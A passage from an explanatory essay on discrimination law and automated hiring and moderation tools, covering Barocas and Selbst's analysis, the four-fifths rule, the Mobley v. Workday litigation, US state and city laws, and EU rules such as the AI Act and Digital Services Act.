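The most influential analysis of such cases is *Big Data's Disparate Impact* by Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst (2016). They argue that using sex itself as a feature is disparate treatment, even if it makes predictions more accurate. Using a model that reaches a similar result through biased examples or proxies usually does not count as disparate treatment, because the employer did not intend the result. A court could go either way on a tool that penalises the word "women's", because the word is a less direct sign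 of the applicant's sex than a record of it, but more direct than an ordinary proxy. An employer that deliberately chose a proxy to exclude women would be liable, but Barocas and Selbst point out that such intent is hard to prove.

A claim of disparate impact could fail because the overall gap in hiring rates between women and men is too small. In the earlier example, applicants whose résumés contained "women's" got a job half as often as the rest. Suppose that 2,000 of the 10,000 applicants were women, including all 400 who used the word.

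| | Applicants | Hired | Share hired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women who used the word | 400 | 20 | 5% |
| Other women | 1,600 | 160 | 10% |
| All women | 2,000 | 180 | 9% |
| Men | 8,000 | 800 | 10% |

The word halved the chances of the women who used it, but most women did not. The ratio for women as a whole is therefore 0.90, and the company passes the four-fifths rule.

A model that penalises only proxies for gender, such as softball or career gaps, could do more damage than one that penalises explicit references to women if the proxies affect more women. Disparate treatment would rarely apply, so an applicant would usually have to claim disparate impact. She would normally have to identify the specific practice that caused the disparity, and could hardly single out one of 50,000 weights. But Title VII allows her to challenge a whole decision process if its parts cannot be separated.

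The employer would then have to justify the model, and Barocas and Selbst doubt that this would be difficult. Courts have accepted practices that predict success at work, and machine learning is designed to find correlations that do this. A model could therefore be lawful even if its correlations come from past prejudice. In *Data-Driven Discrimination at Work* (2017), the law professor Pauline Kim argues that a correlation should not be enough to justify a model, and that employers should have to show that their models are free of problems such as biased data.

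An employer's position is weaker if the model learned from recruiters' decisions, because predicting those decisions well does not prove that the model predicts good work. Amazon's tool would probably have failed this step, since its results were close to random.

Repairing a model also carries a legal risk. The 1991 law forbids employers to adjust test scores, or use different cutoffs, based on race or sex, so an employer cannot lower the threshold for women, even to make the error rates equal. Courts have not settled whether an employer may use data on sex during training and then leave it out of individual decisions, as Žliobaitė proposes.

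### Suing the supplier: Mobley v. Workday

The most important test of these rules is a lawsuit against a software maker rather than the employers that use its products. Workday supplies recruitment tools to thousands of organisations. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, complained about the company to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces these laws. According to Mealey's *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit* (2025), the agency dismissed his complaint in November 2022, and he sued Workday in February 2023.

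The court dismissed the first version of the lawsuit in January 2024 but let Mobley amend it, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. In the *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), he alleged that Workday's tools screen out applicants who are African American, disabled or over 40. He said he had applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform since 2017 and that every employer had turned him down. One rejection arrived at 1.50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

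Workday replied that it only sells software. Title VII applies to employers, which it defines to include "any agent" of an employer. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), Judge Rita Lin held that a supplier can be an agent if employers delegate to it a job that is traditionally theirs, such as rejecting applicants. She contrasted this with an employer using a spreadsheet to sort applicants by date of birth and then rejecting everyone over 40. The spreadsheet's maker would not be liable, because its program takes no part in deciding whom to hire.

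Lin's main argument for this reading was that the law would otherwise have a gap. She imagined a supplier that secretly designs its tool to reject everyone who attended a historically Black college. The employers who use the tool do not know this, so they have no intent to discriminate. Unless the supplier is also covered, nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination.

Lin let the disparate impact claims go ahead but dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination. Mobley argued that Workday knew about the effects of its tools, but appeal courts had already ruled that awareness of a harmful effect is not intent. Lin accepted several kinds of support for the claim that the tools could have caused Mobley's rejections, including research on biased algorithms and the example of Amazon's abandoned tool. She also found it plausible that the software could infer his race and age from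 his college, Morehouse, and his graduation year, 1995.

At this stage a judge must assume that the facts in the complaint are true, so the ruling is not evidence that the tools discriminate. Mobley's long run of rejections is also weak evidence. If each application had an independent 5 per cent chance of passing the first screening, about six in every 1,000 people who applied 100 times would be rejected every time through bad luck alone.

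### The age-discrimination collective

In May 2025 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California allowed other people to join the claim about age. Its *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) covers people aged 40 and over who applied through Workday's platform since September 2020 and were "denied employment recommendations". The phrase means that Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened them, that the result was not a recommendation to hire, and that the employer received this result or the software rejected them automatically.

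One of the tools, Candidate Skills Match, compares an applicant's skills with the job advertisement and reports a match such as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". A person with a "low" match could qualify as a member, although the court left the two sides to agree on the cutoff. Members do not have to show that they would have got the job, because the alleged injury is having to compete on unequal terms. A claim for money may require them to show more.

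Workday objected that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in this period. Lin answered that a company cannot avoid notifying people just because it is accused of discriminating against so many. The standard for preliminary certification is low, and certification only means that people receive notice and can join. Workday could still ask the court later to break up the collective.

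In March 2026, according to HR Dive, Lin rejected Workday's argument that federal age discrimination law does not protect job applicants. In May another judge refused to make Workday hand over the results of its own bias tests. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data* that attorney-client privilege protected the results because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the findings. This weakens the hope that algorithms will make discrimination easier to prove, since a company can test its software thoroughly and still keep the results from the people suing it.

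On 22 June 2026 Lin mostly denied another request by Workday to dismiss parts of the case. Workday had argued that California's anti-discrimination law does not cover people in other states who apply for jobs outside California. *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (Insurance Journal, 2026) reports that she held it can, because Workday allegedly took part in the discrimination from its Californian headquarters. According to the law firm Duane Morris's *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, she allowed one plaintiff to argue that the tools infer illness from proxies such as medical leave. She dismissed another plaintiff's claim of discrimination against Asian Americans, and a theory about Workday's hiring of its own staff, because the plaintiffs had added them without permission.

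### Workday's defence

By November 2026 more than 15,000 people had joined the age claim. The plaintiffs had also asked to represent much larger classes of applicants, alleging discrimination by race, sex, age and disability. On 10 November Workday opposed those classes and asked the court to break up the age collective. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises its arguments:

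- Employers decide whom to reject, and each employer chooses whether to switch on the tools and how to set them up.
- The three tools in dispute came from two companies, which trained them on different data.
- For the great majority of the 15,000, there is no evidence that the AI features scored or screened them at all.
- The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data that Workday handed over do not include it, and gave no opinion on what caused the rejections.
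- Applicants report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed tool as from the nearly 500 that had not.

The comparison between employers is a reasonable challenge, since software that is switched off cannot have caused a rejection, but it does not show that the tools are fair. Most applicants for most jobs are rejected or hear nothing, so the plaintiffs' accounts would look similar even if the tools considerably lowered older applicants' chances. A proper test would compare how often older and younger applicants advanced with the tools on and off, which requires data on age. Graduation years could serve as a proxy for age, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California suggested for notifying people.

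The court will hear both requests on 9 March 2027. If Workday succeeds in breaking up the collective, its members would have to sue one by one, which few could afford. No court has found that Workday's software discriminated against anyone. Lin's ruling on agents comes from a single trial court, so other courts do not have to follow it. Under that ruling, the supplier may be liable as well as the employers.

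### The federal retreat

The federal government supported Mobley at first. The EEOC argued against dismissing his case and relied on its own guidance on AI in hiring, which it later deleted, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules. In September 2025 the EEOC told its staff to close pending complaints based only on disparate impact.

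An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so applicants can still bring disparate impact claims themselves. But they have lost an agency that could investigate for them and demand an employer's records. The loss matters more for software than for an openly stated rule such as a diploma requirement, because an applicant usually cannot tell that a program scored her, let alone how it scored everyone else.

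### State and city laws

Some states have moved in the opposite direction. Since October 2025, California regulations have required employers to keep data from automated hiring systems for four years, and have made an employer's efforts to test for bias relevant to its defence. Since January 2026, Illinois has forbidden employers to use AI that has a discriminatory effect, or to use postal codes as a proxy for a protected group. Connecticut's law, which took effect on 1 October 2026, stops employers from using AI as a defence against a discrimination claim, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026).

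Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, forbids developing or using AI with the intent to discriminate, and specifies that a disparate impact alone is not enough to prove intent. An employer using a model that had accidentally learned to penalise the word "women's" would probably not break this law, but could still break Title VII.

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, allows employers to use certain automated hiring tools only if an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants that it uses the tool. The auditor calculates the same ratio as in the four-fifths rule, for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. For tools that give scores, the auditor compares how often each group scores above the median.

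The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer may publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool. It doesn't cover sexual orientation, age or disability, though the last two are central to the Workday case. It applies only if a tool replaces human judgement or substantially assists it, and employers decide whether theirs does. For *Null Compliance* (2024), by Lucas Wright and colleagues, student investigators checked 391 employers and found published audits from only 18. Some of the others may not use tools that the law covers, but outsiders have no way of knowing.

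Mills puts the penalties at up to $1,500 a day for each violation. The city's consumer and worker protection department relied mainly on complaints to find violations, but received almost none. In December 2025 the state comptroller's auditors reported that the department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. They also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, which misdirected three-quarters of them.

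### European rules on recruitment systems

The European Union's AI Act classes systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk. Suppliers will have to examine their training data for bias, document how the system works, and design it so that people can oversee it. Employers will have to assign trained staff to that oversight, monitor the system, and tell applicants about its use. Anyone significantly affected by a decision will be able to ask for an explanation of the system's role. Fines for breaking these duties can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

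The EU has postponed the start of these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. They divide responsibility between supplier and employer in advance, whereas American courts are deciding this case by case. The act also allows suppliers to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. This would help where data protection law prevents a company from checking its own system.

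Older European laws already forbid indirect discrimination, which resembles disparate impact, and they can shift the burden of proof to the employer earlier than US law does. In the *Danfoss* case of 1989, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that if employees could not tell how a pay system worked and women earned less on average, the employer had to prove that the system did not discriminate. A rejected applicant could make a similar argument about an opaque recruiting tool.

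In the *SCHUFA* case of 2023, the same court considered whether a company that only supplies a score is responsible for decisions based on it. It held that a credit agency's score is itself an automated decision under data protection law if lenders rely heavily on it. The same reasoning might apply to suppliers of recruiting scores, and it is close to Lin's in the Workday case.

### Why text classifiers mostly fall outside these laws

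Anti-discrimination laws apply to particular activities, such as employment, housing and credit. A website that hides the comment "I am a gay man" is not making a decision about any of these. If an employer used the same classifier to vet applicants' social media posts, Title VII would apply, and the worse score it gives posts containing the word "gay" could be evidence of discrimination.

The federal law on public accommodations in the United States forbids hotels, restaurants and theatres to discriminate by race, colour, religion or national origin. It does not mention sex or sexual orientation, and courts have generally refused to treat websites as public accommodations. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act also protects websites from most lawsuits over what they remove or leave up, and the constitutional right to free speech covers many of their editorial choices. A federal court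 in California dismissed *Divino Group v. Google*, in which LGBTQ video-makers alleged that YouTube's software restricted their videos because of their identities.

European equality law has a similar gap. EU law bans racial discrimination in both employment and goods and services, but it bans discrimination based on religion or sexual orientation only in employment. Many countries' own laws go further. Google's sentiment analyser is even harder to bring under such laws, because its scores in the journalist's test did not deny anyone a service.

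### What platforms must report about their errors

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to tell users why they removed or restricted a post, including whether they used automated means. Users can complain, and the platform may not let software alone decide the complaint. If a platform removes a harmless comment because it contains the word "gay", the user who posted it can therefore have a person review the decision.

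Platforms also have to publish reports on their moderation at least once a year, with exemptions for small companies. The reports must describe the automated systems, their purpose and their safeguards, and give indicators of their accuracy and possible error rate. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU have to report twice a year and break down the accuracy figures by language.

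The act does not require platforms to break down their error rates by the group a post mentions, so a platform can meet its duty by reporting an overall rate even if the rate for comments about a particular religion is much higher. If the platform estimated its errors from successful appeals, the figure would also leave out everyone who did not appeal and most of the hateful posts the software missed.

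A further duty on the largest platforms could expose such gaps. Every year they must assess the risks their services pose to fundamental rights, including the right not to suffer discrimination, and consider how their moderation systems contribute. They must reduce the risks they find, and independent auditors check their work. Approved researchers can request internal data to study these risks, and could use it to calculate error rates for comments about Jewish or gay people.
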